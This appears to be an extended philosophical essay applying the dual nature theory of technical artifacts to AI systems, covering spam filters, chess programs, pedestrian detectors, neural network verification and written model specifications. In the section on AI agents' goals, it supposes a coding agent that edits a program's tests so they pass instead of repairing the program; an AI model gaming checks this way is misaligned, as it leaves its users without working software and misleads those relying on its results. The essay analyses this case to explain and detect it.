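They accepted that engineered artifacts might need further subdivision and excluded poems and works of art. They also set social objects such as money apart, because people can understand much of what money is without knowing what banknotes are made of.

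### Whether the thesis neglects matter

Vaccari thinks highly of the Delft account of how people ascribe functions, but denies that a theory of what people are justified in believing about artifacts can also establish what artifacts are. The ICE theory, for example, requires the university's administrator to have a justified belief that the spam filter can do its job, but doesn't explain what it is for the filter to have that capacity.

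In 2009, Pieter Vermaas tried to close this gap by requiring that the artifact actually have the capacity. Vaccari objects that the capacity is still only a belief, because designers select an artifact for what they believe it can do. This objection goes too far, because whether the filter can separate spam from wanted mail is a fact about the filter, and every designer could be wrong about it. The objection is more convincing as a complaint that the theory doesn't explain capacities.

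Vaccari also objects that matter enters the Delft account only as a constraint on what designers can achieve, although materials and existing technology often guide design. Text messaging, for instance, began as a side feature of mobile phones. He cites research on potters and furniture designers whose ideas develop while they work with the material, rather than beforehand.

Another philosopher he cites, Stephen Mumford, questions the division between structure and function. If a structure consists of parts with causal powers, and functions are such powers, then the two are not different in kind, which would undermine the claim that artifacts have two natures. But someone who knew everything a steel rod could do would still have to learn which of those things people sell it for.

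Vaccari's criticism therefore does not refute the weak reading, but it is a useful warning that an explainer who starts from a system's function may describe only the features that serve that function. The structural description should include the spam filter's tendency to give Portuguese messages higher scores, even though nobody intended it, because lecturers who correspond in Portuguese will lose mail.

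### Artifacts with a history

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who published his main book on technical objects in 1958, thought of a technical object as a line of development rather than a single device. For him, the steam engine was the whole sequence of engine designs. *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (De Vries, 2008) compares this idea with the Delft account.

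One of Simondon's examples is the pentode, a vacuum tube that amplifies electrical signals. Its ancestor, the triode, has a cathode that emits electrons, an anode that captures them, and a grid between them that regulates the flow. Electrical coupling between the grid and the anode could make the current oscillate by itself, so engineers added a second grid as a shield. The new grid also increased amplification from between 30 and 50 times to as much as 200 times. But electrons striking the anode now released other electrons, which disturbed the flow. In 1926, Bernard Tellegen of the Philips laboratory added a third grid, which dealt with this problem and also helped control the current.

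Simondon called this kind of development "concretization". At first each part has one function, and later parts take on several functions at once. A list of the pentode's parts includes the third grid, and "it amplifies signals" describes the tube's function, but neither explains how the grid came to be there. The history of the tube's development connects the two descriptions by explaining this.

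Software has similar leftovers. Suppose the instructions for the electricity supplier's chat assistant include the line "Never mention the winter discount." Somebody added it after customers demanded a discount that had expired. A new developer who doesn't know this might delete the line as pointless, or keep it after the supplier brings the discount back.

Simondon agreed that neither a material description nor a description of intentions is enough, but de Vries finds little argument for this in Simondon's work and prefers the Delft account for its rigour. De Vries also doubts some of Simondon's bolder claims, such as that natural objects combine functions and parts best. Simondon's main objection to a static account concerns what sort of thing an artifact is, so it affects the strong reading. An explainer can accept two descriptions and add a history to connect them.

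### Intentions other than function

*The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011) raises the objection that most affects explainers. Vaesen accepts the distinction between the physical and the intentional, but argues that the Delft philosophers wrongly equate the intentional side with function. People intend many things for artifacts besides their function.

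In 1983, the British firm W&T Avery introduced a shop scale, and in 1986 it released a redesigned model with the same function. The new scale had four main components instead of eight, and workers or machines could add each of them from above, which made it cheaper to build. Explaining how the scale weighs vegetables would not explain this design, because the firm's intention was to save money.

Vaesen gives the example of the Tricho System, which removed facial hair with X-rays in the 1920s. It performed its function but also caused skin cancer. One could object that its function was *safe* hair removal, at which it failed. Vaesen replies that a razor must also not electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and that the list of such requirements is endless. If all these requirements were part of its function, no functional description would be complete or informative.

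Stating a standard separately from the function helps with part of this problem. "It removes hair" can be the function and "without injuring the skin" part of the standard. An explainer then needs to mention only the dangers realistic for that device. But this solution doesn't cover the cheaper scale, because ease of manufacture isn't part of how well a scale weighs.

The Delft philosophers replied in *Dual-nature and collectivist frameworks for technical artefacts* (Houkes, Kroes and colleagues, 2011). They distinguished two readings of their framework and defended the weaker one, on which Vaesen's points supplement the framework rather than compete with it. The weaker reading fits the reply to Mitcham, which already counted beauty and cultural meaning among an artifact's intentional properties. It fits less well with Kroes's statement, quoted by Vaesen, that a complete description covers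 functional and structural features.

Vaesen's objection, unlike Mitcham's and Vaccari's, also counts against the weak reading if the second description covers only function. The remedy is to widen that description, as the Paderborn researchers did with Relevance, which also helps keep explanations honest. For example, the electricity supplier might choose a small language model because it is cheap to run. The model may well also answer faster, so an explainer who relates every design choice to the customers' needs might wrongly give speed as the supplier's reason.

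### Do communities make artifacts what they are?

In *The bootstrapped artefact*, Schyfter (2009) argues that the Delft philosophers treat function as a given when they should explain it as a product of social practice. Drawing on the Strong Programme, a school in the sociology of science, Schyfter distinguishes three kinds of thing. A cat would remain the same animal if everyone called it a monkey. A group has a leader only because its members treat someone as their leader. A waiter's corkscrew is in between. The piece of metal exists whatever people think, but it is a corkscrew only because a community calls it one and uses it to open bottles.

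The community also sets the norms. A shop assistant will correct a customer who points at a corkscrew and asks for a "handsaw", and waiters teach one another the right way to open a bottle. Each time people follow the practice, they help to maintain it. Schyfter concludes that use generates function, rather than the other way round, and that a corkscrew has a single social status as an artifact instead of two natures.

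Schyfter says that another piece of metal would become a corkscrew if the community began to include it "in name and practice". Waiters could easily call a teaspoon a corkscrew, but they couldn't use it as one, because it can't pull a cork. So even on the collectivist view, an explanation has to describe the metal as well as the community's use of it, which is all that the weak reading requires.

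Schyfter's claim that the Delft philosophers treat function as a fixed essence is also too broad. Houkes and Vermaas deny that function is an artifact's essence and characterise artifacts by the use plans in which people embed them.

Houkes and colleagues think the collectivist and dual nature accounts analyse most typical cases about equally well, in different words, but that the dual nature account does better with one-of-a-kind artifacts and defective types. A script that an administrator writes for her own use is a one-of-a-kind artifact. It has a purpose and can fail at it, although no community has a practice of using it. *Technical artefacts* allows for such cases by treating artifacts as necessarily intentional but not necessarily social, so Robinson Crusoe could invent one alone on his island.

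When many people use a system, the collectivist view is still a good guide to whose purpose to describe. If doctors at one hospital treat the software's estimate as an order and doctors at another treat it as a suggestion, the same software has a different role at each hospital. An explanation for new doctors should describe how doctors at the hospital they are joining use it.

### One chess move under three schemes

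Two influential schemes have three parts instead of two. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three stances, or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour using its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

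The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers how the hardware carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums because a bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. It may add the digits from right to left, using gears or transistors.

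A simple chess program shows how these schemes compare with the dual nature thesis. Suppose the program is playing White and has a knight on f5, while Black has a king on g8 and a queen on d5. If the knight moves to e7, it attacks both, and no Black piece can capture it there. Black has to move the king, and the knight then takes the queen. The knight could instead take a pawn on h6, but another pawn would then capture it.

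The program looks three moves ahead: its own move, Black's reply and its own next move. It counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3 and a queen as 9, and assumes that Black will choose the reply that leaves White worst off. The program moves the knight to e7 because that wins 9 points, while taking the pawn wins 1 and loses 3, for a total of −2.

| Scheme | Part | Account of the move |
|---|---|---|
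| Dual nature thesis | Structural description | The program compares positions three moves ahead by the value of the pieces, and e7 scores highest |
| | Functional description | The program is for giving its owner a strong opponent, and strong opponents win queens when they can |
| Dennett's stances | Physical stance | The voltages in the chip lead to others that make the screen show the knight on e7 |
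| | Design stance | A program built to choose the highest-scoring move will choose e7 |
| | Intentional stance | The program wants to win and knows that e7 wins the queen, so it moves there |
| Marr's levels | Computational level | The program finds the move that gains most against the best reply, because extra pieces usually win games |
| | Algorithmic level | It lists the possible moves and replies, adds up the pieces and works backwards |
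| | Implementational level | The chip stores the board as a pattern of bits and compares the scores with its circuits |

Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels both belong to the structural description, but it is often useful to separate them. A second program might choose the same move using a different algorithm, one that skips lines of play that can't change the result, and both programs could run on the same chip.

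Marr's computational level is harder to classify because it combines an input-output mapping with a reason for computing it. The mapping alone belongs to the structural description, as Kroes and Meijers argued against the philosopher David Baird, who wanted to define an artifact's function as a reliable association of inputs with outputs. They pointed out that every physical system has countless such associations, regardless of what anyone wants from it. Marr's reason for the computation is closer to a functional description, but it can be given without saying who wants the output or what for.

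Dennett's design stance combines structure and function, since it predicts what an artifact will do by assuming that it works properly. Vaesen therefore counts Dennett among the forerunners of the dual nature thesis. If a chess program loses its queen because of a programming error, that assumption fails and somebody has to examine the code.

Only the intentional stance has no counterpart in the dual nature thesis. The Delft philosophers used "intentional" to refer to the intentions of people who design and use the artifact, whereas Dennett uses it to refer to beliefs and desires he ascribes to the program itself. These desires can conflict with people's intentions. If a parent buys the chess program so that a child can enjoy learning the game, a program that wins every game in ten moves satisfies the desire to win that Dennett would ascribe to it, but it doesn't serve the parent's purpose.

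The intentional stance lets an onlooker who knows chess predict the move to e7 without having seen any code, but it can also mislead. If the only winning plan takes five moves, a program that looks three moves ahead will miss it. Someone who treats the program as a rational player would expect it to find the plan, unless they knew how far it searches.

### Do AI agents need a description of their own goals?

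Programmers wrote the chess program's apparent goal into its scoring rule. AI agents, which choose their own steps in long tasks, can be more puzzling. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program until it passes all its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. The functional description implies that the agent has failed, because the company wanted working software, but it doesn't indicate what the agent will do next. The cause of the agent's behavior is somewhere in the weights and the instructions, but nobody can find it by reading the weights.

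A description of the agent's apparent goal could help: "It acts to get the tests to pass, whether or not the program works." This predicts that in another task the agent might make a program print the expected answers without calculating them. A description like this needs testing against alternatives, such as the possibility that the agent takes the quickest way to end a task. To test between these two, the company could allow the agent to stop at any time by reporting failure. An agent that takes the quickest way to end a task would often stop, while one that acts to pass the tests would carry on.

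For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters if people can reliably predict its behaviour in this way. Other philosophers also require suitable internal states. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), argue that language models meet key conditions for representing the world, drawn from several theories of representation. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

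*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests describing a chat assistant as playing a character, so that people can use words like "thinks" and "wants" without assuming that a human-like mind is behind them. The paper illustrates the need for caution with a game of twenty questions, in which the assistant says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the assistant may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one each time. But the result depends on the system, because an assistant that keeps private notes could write down an object at the start and stick to it.

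Role play also makes an assistant's statements about its goals weak evidence. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text by people who wrote about their goals, so a model can produce such statements whether or not it has any goals. Its behavior across varied tasks is better evidence.

*Technical artefacts* is stricter, using the word "goal" only for human action to avoid confusion. Kroes grants, for the sake of argument, that missiles that track their targets have goals independent of what their designers and users intend, but he doubts that such goals involve anything like human intentional states.

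"The agent wanted to pass the tests" can sound like a complete explanation while leaving out the people responsible. Developers may have rewarded the agent in training whenever tests passed, or the company may have given it permission to change files it had no need to touch. An account of the agent's apparent goal should therefore include whatever is known about these causes.

But banning all talk of goals would deprive users of a useful prediction. Whether such talk amounts to a third description depends on whether the agent really has desires. If its apparent goal is only a pattern in its behaviour, the structural description can include the goal as a summary of what the system tends to do. If the agent does have desires, they are intentional properties, but they don't belong in the functional description, which covers what people want from the system. The reply to Mitcham allowed for only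 two classes of properties, so the intentional class would then contain both people's aims and the agent's, which could conflict.

An explainer doesn't have to settle which is true, because the sentence "In our trials, the agent changed the tests when it could not repair the program" is accurate either way and shows why the company should lock the test files. For the spam filter, talk of goals adds nothing, because "it wants to keep spam out of your inbox" only repeats what the filter is for.

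## Judging whether a trained model fits the framework

An explanation that connects an AI system's structure with its function assumes that people built the structure to serve that function. This assumption holds for a screwdriver and for a chess program with hand-written rules, but less obviously for a trained model, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing. Functions, Implementations, and Correctness in Deep Learning*, argue that the functions of a deep-learning model depend more on its data than on its algorithms, that the model implements no specification, and that developers can validate it by experiment but can't judge it correct.

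### How ordinary software meets a specification

A specification states what a system must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. The intention is the customers' wish for fewer such calls, and the specification turns it into requirements: keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it at fixed intervals, check each incoming call against it, and reject any that match. A programmer then chooses an algorithm and writes the code, and a phone runs it.

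The philosopher Raymond Turner argues that each of these levels is functional for the level below and structural for the level above, which it implements. The algorithm defines what the code has to do, and it is also how the app meets the specification. Software of this kind therefore fits the dual nature thesis at every level.

A specification differs from a description even if they contain the same words. In Turner's phrase, a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artifact, so a program is correct if it does what its specification requires. If an app and its specification disagree, the programmer has to change the app, whereas a naturalist whose description of a bird doesn't match the bird has to change the description.

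### The argument from self-driving cars

Angius and Plebe illustrate their argument with autonomous vehicles. They contrast coding, or ordinary programming, with "curing", by which they mean looking after the data a model learns from. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for the model that finds pedestrians in the car's camera images.

They begin by asking where the model's behaviour comes from. Suppose two firms use the same network layout and training engine. One trains on street photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians, and the other on photographs in which people have marked the traffic signs. The first firm gets a pedestrian detector and the second a sign detector, although they used the same code. If the pedestrian detector later misses people with umbrellas, the firm has no line of code about umbrellas to correct, so it collects photographs of people with umbrellas,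 marks them and trains the model again.

This is right about the training engine, but the call-blocking app's code should be compared with the learned model, a second algorithm that training produces and that determines the output for every image. The training engine is more like a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions but does not determine what the app does.

On this comparison, the data take the place of the programmer's code. They are a poor substitute because code covers every input and examples do not. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. Both y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2) fit them. For x = 3, the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 5, and nothing in the examples favours either.

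When it uses the word "function", the argument must also distinguish what the detector does, which depends on the data, from what it is for, which depends on the people who ordered it. If the firm trains it on badly marked photographs, the result is a bad pedestrian detector rather than a good detector of something else.

Angius and Plebe next deny that the model is an implementation. Turner distinguishes three notions of implementation, and the detector does not fit any of them easily. On the intentional notion, the specification lays down everything the system may do. For the detector, it would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why developers use machine learning. On the extensional notion, each state of the system corresponds to a state in the specification, but no specification of the detector contains such states.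 The empirical notion only requires people to establish a match by testing, but something still has to prescribe the right result for each test.

The marked photographs do this only partly. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* points out that no dataset can cover every situation a vehicle may meet. It proposes generating artificial scenes for training, which would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them.

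Mistakes in the data are a more basic problem, and they occur in practice. Chan, Li and colleagues discuss them in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*. Suppose someone labels a pedestrian as a lamp post. If the labelled photographs were the specification, a detector that reported a lamp post would be correct. But developers would correct the label, so they must be relying on a standard they had before collecting any photographs, namely that the car should detect people. The labelled photographs are fallible evidence of what the firm wants.

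If being correct means agreeing with a specification, and the detector has no specification to implement, nobody can call it correct. Angius and Plebe replace correctness with "experimental computational validity". The firm might run the detector on new photographs and learn that it finds 998 of every 1,000 pedestrians by day and 940 by night. These results show how well it works in conditions like those of the test, but not how well it works in fog.

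Large hand-written programs are in much the same position as trained models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, highly complex programs are practically impossible to specify formally, and from the late 1970s computer scientists turned to statistical estimates of reliability. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was talking about hand-written code when he remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Such code can in principle be proved correct, but the difference in practice is smaller than the argument suggests.

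The dual nature thesis also requires that a thing can work well or badly, not that it is correct in this sense. Nobody proves a screwdriver correct, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian works badly whether or not its detector implements anything. So Angius and Plebe could be right about implementation, and the detector would still be a technical artifact. But it would lack the chain of levels that connects the call-blocking app's purpose with each line of its code, so an explainer would have to connect the detector's structure and purpose in some other way.

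### Proving something about a trained network

Engineers have written down requirements for some trained networks and used proofs to check whether the networks meet them, so the claim that nobody can judge a deep-learning model correct is too strong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest standard test case, a network that controls an aircraft. The network receives five measurements of an approaching aircraft, the "intruder", such as its distance and the relative speeds. It returns one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

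The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated nine properties that the network should have. One is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Each property has the form

for every input x, if P(x), then Q(f(x))

where f is the network's input-output mapping, P is a condition on the measurements and Q is a condition on the advice. A program called a verifier either finds measurements that break the rule or establishes that there are none. In the second case, the network is correct with respect to that property, including for measurements that nobody ever tested.

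Nine properties are far from a full specification. A network could satisfy the property about an intruder directly ahead by always advising a sharp left turn. Engineers can state these properties only because the inputs are named quantities. "Directly ahead" corresponds to a range of angles, but there is no known range of pixel values for "a pedestrian is crossing."

For images, engineers can state a different kind of property, called robustness. A network f is robust around an image x̂ if

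for every x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small numbers. In words, a slight change to the image should change the output only slightly. Even very accurate networks often fail this requirement, and changes too small for people to see can alter their answers. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that networks can't learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns images outside the dataset. People therefore have to state some requirements, even for systems that learn from examples. But a detector that answered "no pedestrian" to everything would be perfectly robust, so robustness can't replace the requirement to find pedestrians.

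A proof may also apply to something slightly different from the system in the aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues report that verifiers may treat the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. They want verification to cover the programs people actually run. Within these limits, proof can establish that some trained networks are partly correct.

### Nobody chose the weights

Another argument against applying the framework is that developers set the conditions under which a model forms but don't decide what develops inside it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise call such systems grown and not crafted in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

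People often explain a designed object by asking what its designer needed and finding the part that meets that need, as Edison did when he explained the slots in his phonograph's mouthpiece. This method works because somebody had a reason for the part. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how the parts of a deep network take on specialised roles during training that are "frequently unanticipated by designers". When no designer anticipated a part's role, nobody had a reason for it, so this method cannot explain the part.

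The same gap appears when a system needs repair. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* notes that someone who wants to understand an ordinary program can study the code or ask the people who wrote it. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program's developers share a theory of it, which matters more than the documentation and which they need to modify the program sensibly. A language model's developers have a theory of how they trained it, but none has a comparable theory of its weights.

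The argument rules out explaining particular weights or neurons by a designer's choices. The whole model could still be an artifact, because people can give a function to a structure that nobody chose. Someone who finds a flat stone and keeps it to hold a door open has adapted it for a purpose, and shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep without choosing any genes. The loan model is an even closer comparison. Nobody at the bank chose its weight of 0.04 for income, because the training engine calculated it from old loans, but an applicant can still follow the formula and the bank's reason for using it.

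### Design by selection

Apart from the weights, developers choose the data, the training objective and the tests, and they discard models that do badly. This might count as design by selection, in which people specify what they want and keep whatever provides it.

Much work on AI ethics already treats training in this way. According to Ratti, one branch of the field assumes that unfair or unsafe outputs are often design failures, which developers can correct by changing a system's components. In the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, one side accused the other of measuring discrimination with the wrong notion of fairness. That accusation makes sense only if somebody could have chosen a different measure.

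Identical copies strengthen the case for design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero point out that one telephone can be defective compared with others of its type, but all copies of a piece of software behave alike if the hardware works. A software fault therefore lies in the design. If every copy of a pedestrian detector misses people with umbrellas, it is sensible to look for the cause in the firm's choice of photographs and tests.

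Selection can therefore give the whole model a function, but whether it also gives functions to the parts is harder to say. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, and their colour makes no difference.

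Now suppose the university compares two spam filters and keeps the one that catches more spam. That filter also gives higher scores to messages in Portuguese. If this tendency didn't help the filter get chosen, it is a by-product, like the green colour, and has no function. The selection account can give a function to a part of the network that did help, just as it gives functions to hearts even though natural selection acts on whole animals.

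The test messages may have contained a lot of Portuguese spam, in which case the part that raises the scores of Portuguese messages helped the filter to win. On the selection account, raising those scores might then be the part's function, even though nobody at the university wanted that and lecturers who write to colleagues in Lisbon would call it a fault. On an intentional account, the part has no such function.

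An explainer can avoid the dispute by stating the part's causal role and the evidence for it: "This part raises the scores of Portuguese messages, and the filter catches less spam in our tests when we remove it." This wording does not imply that anybody wanted the part, and the university can learn from it what it would lose by removing the part.

### Written specifications of behaviour

Unlike the makers of a pedestrian detector, the makers of chat assistants can answer Angius and Plebe by pointing to the long documents they publish about how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it several times. Among other things, it ranks instructions, so that a company's instructions generally take priority over those of its customers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It puts safety and ethics ahead of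 helpfulness when they conflict, and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules.

Turner's criterion for a specification was that when an artifact does not match it, the artifact has to change. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec* and that it is working to bring them closer, which gives the document this authority. Holding back a model would be stronger evidence, because the company would give up more by doing so. If a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and the company delays the release instead of relaxing its standard to fit the model, it is treating the standard as a specification.

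Companies sometimes revise specifications, and Turner allows for this. Programmers may discover that a requirement is too expensive, or that it doesn't express what the customers wanted. But if a company rewrote the document every time a model broke a rule, the document would only describe the latest model and would no longer be a specification. An outsider can check for this by comparing the dates and contents of the revisions with the failures that preceded them.

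**Writing a specification for a model doesn't make the model an implementation of it.** Suppose a company trains a model, then writes down how a good assistant should behave, and finds that the model complies in 95 of 100 tests. The document played no part in making the model, so the match is partly luck. The connection is closer if the document guided the training. Anthropic says it uses its constitution this way, for instance to produce training material.

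Even then, the connection is looser than the one between the call-blocking app and its requirements. Anyone can check whether a phone number is on a list. Some rules for assistants are nearly as clear. If the electricity supplier tells its assistant to discuss only electricity, a tester can ask for a poem and see whether the assistant writes one. But two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer complies with "Be helpful." The document also can't be divided into steps that correspond to steps in the network.

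A company may use a staff handbook to train a new employee and dismiss the employee for ignoring the standard it sets, but nobody would call the employee an implementation of the handbook. A specification for a language model may likewise define good and bad behaviour without describing how the model produces it. Angius and Plebe could accept this and keep their claim about implementation. But the functional description needs a standard of good and bad behaviour, and these documents supply one.

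The standard still comes only from the developer. Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero argue that users, sellers and lawmakers also help to determine when software is correct. The customer with the doubled bill, for example, would also require an assistant to get her refund right.

### Implementation without intentions

Angius and Plebe limit their claim to definitions of implementation that follow an intentional theory of functions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) instead draw on deep learning to give a causal account of what it is for a system to implement a computation.

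Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. If so, some part of the network should hold the intermediate sum. The researcher gives the network 4, 5 and 6, and records the state of the part she suspects holds that sum, which should represent 9. She then gives it 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that part's state with the recorded one. If she is right, the network will answer 12, because it now adds 9 and 3. If such replacements keep producing the predicted answers, she has good evidence that the network carries out those two steps.

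By this standard, a trained network can implement an algorithm that nobody wrote. But the algorithm doesn't determine what the network should do, so if a replacement produces 11, the researcher has to revise her description, as the naturalist does with the bird. The account therefore helps describe the network's structure but doesn't settle what the network is supposed to compute.

Philosophers of computing discuss a simpler case in which a device's structure doesn't even settle which computation it performs, so somebody has to decide what its voltages stand for. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage when both of its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

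### Opacity and the example of aspirin

The remaining objection is that people can't read the structure of a trained model, regardless of who or what produced it. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) contrasts deep networks with conventional programs, which a programmer can stop at a particular line to inspect a failure. A deep network has no such line because the cause of a failure is spread across its weights.

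This is a particular problem for the bridges, because an explainer has to be able to name the feature that serves the purpose. If nobody can, the explanation is only a purpose and a long list of numbers. For example, telling someone that the detector is for finding pedestrians and contains 50 million weights doesn't explain why it missed one.

The history of aspirin suggests that people can manage without this knowledge. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Until then, aspirin still had a function, and doctors knew how to use it.

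One version of the objection is that a thing can't be an artifact with a function unless its makers know how it works. Aspirin is a counterexample, but it doesn't show that makers can explain an artifact without that knowledge. Before 1971, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain and could irritate the stomach, but they couldn't connect the two effects. Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks prostaglandin production explained the irritation as well as the pain relief, because some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining.

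The comparison with aspirin also doesn't answer the argument that nobody chose the weights. Chemists knew aspirin's molecular structure and made it deliberately, but they couldn't explain its effects in the body. The sheepdog is the better example of a structure that nobody chose.

Past experience with aspirin was also easier to rely on because the molecule stayed the same for decades and most patients took it for a few familiar complaints. A company may replace its language model within months, and customers can type anything, so a good record with one version and one kind of request is much weaker evidence about later versions or other kinds of request.

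A better reply to the opacity objection is that a system has structure at several levels, and a listener may need only the readable ones. Rabiza observes that how far explanations of a mechanism go depends on practical considerations and on what the audience wants to know. Single neurons are usually the wrong level for a network. The firm could say, "We had few photographs of people with umbrellas, so the detector often misses them." This connects the training sample to a failure without mentioning weights, and the firm can test it by adding such photographs and training a second model.

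Researchers have found some readable parts inside trained networks. Rabiza describes work at OpenAI on a curve-detecting circuit in the fifth convolutional layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Nobody had designed the curve detectors, which emerged in training. The researchers set out to translate the circuit into an algorithm that people can understand, then rebuild it in a new network from that description. This is a demanding test because a vague description would not be enough to rebuild the circuit.

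Such successes may have a limit. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers the possibility that networks respond to features of images that people can't perceive or understand. Some of these features may be real patterns in the world. Others may be by-products of the method, like lens flares in a photograph, which come from the camera rather than the scene but can still help with prediction. If a detector relies on features of either kind, a researcher could locate them precisely and still have no word for them that a driver would understand.

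### Four systems compared

The objections affect some systems more than others. Four systems cover most of the range: the call-blocking app, the bank's loan model, the pedestrian detector, and the language model behind the electricity supplier's assistant.

| System | Is the function specified? | Did people choose the structure? | Can people read it? | Can they check the bridges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
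| Call-blocking app (hand-written rule) | Yes, as a list of requirements | Yes, every line | Yes | Yes, by reading the code or making a test call |
| Loan model (small regression) | Yes, as an estimate of repayment with a break-even limit | The inputs and the form of the formula, but not the weights | Yes | Yes, by recalculating a decision and comparing estimates with repayments |
| Pedestrian detector (image classifier) | Partly, by examples and target error rates | The layout, data and objective, but not the features it uses | Only some parts | By experiment, in conditions that somebody has tested |
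| Assistant's language model | In prose, with room for disagreement | The layout, data and objectives, but not the weights | Only small fragments | Often for instructions and tools, rarely for the model itself |

Developers have written far more about how a language model should behave than about what a pedestrian looks like. In that respect, a language model has a stronger claim to a specified function than a pedestrian detector does, although its specification is harder to apply.

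Critics of AI often make two separate complaints together, that nobody chose the weights and that nobody can read them. Only the first applies to the loan model, because anyone with a calculator can follow its weights. People chose every line of a large hand-written program, but if they have all left the company, the current staff may be unable to follow it. A formula is unreadable mostly because of its size and the way it combines its inputs. Training matters because it lets people produce unreadable formulas that nobody could have written.

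The loan model also shows that some bridges are hard to check even when the structure is readable. The bank can use the formula to confirm within a minute why it refused an applicant, but it needs its records to learn whether the estimates are reliable. Angius and Plebe's point about experiment therefore applies to a three-input model as well as to a deep network. It also applies to the call-blocking app if the question is whether customers get fewer unwanted calls.

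For the pedestrian detector, the most important bridges connect the data with performance. The firm can check them by training a second model on different photographs, although this is expensive and the result holds only for the conditions tested. Bridges from a circuit to a purpose are rarer. Researchers may know that a circuit responds to curves, but they would need further experiments to show that it helps the car find people.

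The language model is the hardest case, and anyone explaining it should state what kind of support each claim has. Suppose the supplier's assistant wrongly told a customer that she was not entitled to a refund. The supplier could write: "Our instructions require the assistant to check the tariff table before it discusses refunds. The log shows that it did not. We ran your question 200 times, and the assistant skipped the check 14 times. We do not know what in the model causes this. The assistant can now send an answer about refunds only after our own code has made the check." Here the supplier connects the fault with the assistant's purpose, describes a repair that the customer can understand, and admits that it can't explain the model itself. The repair doesn't depend on such an explanation.
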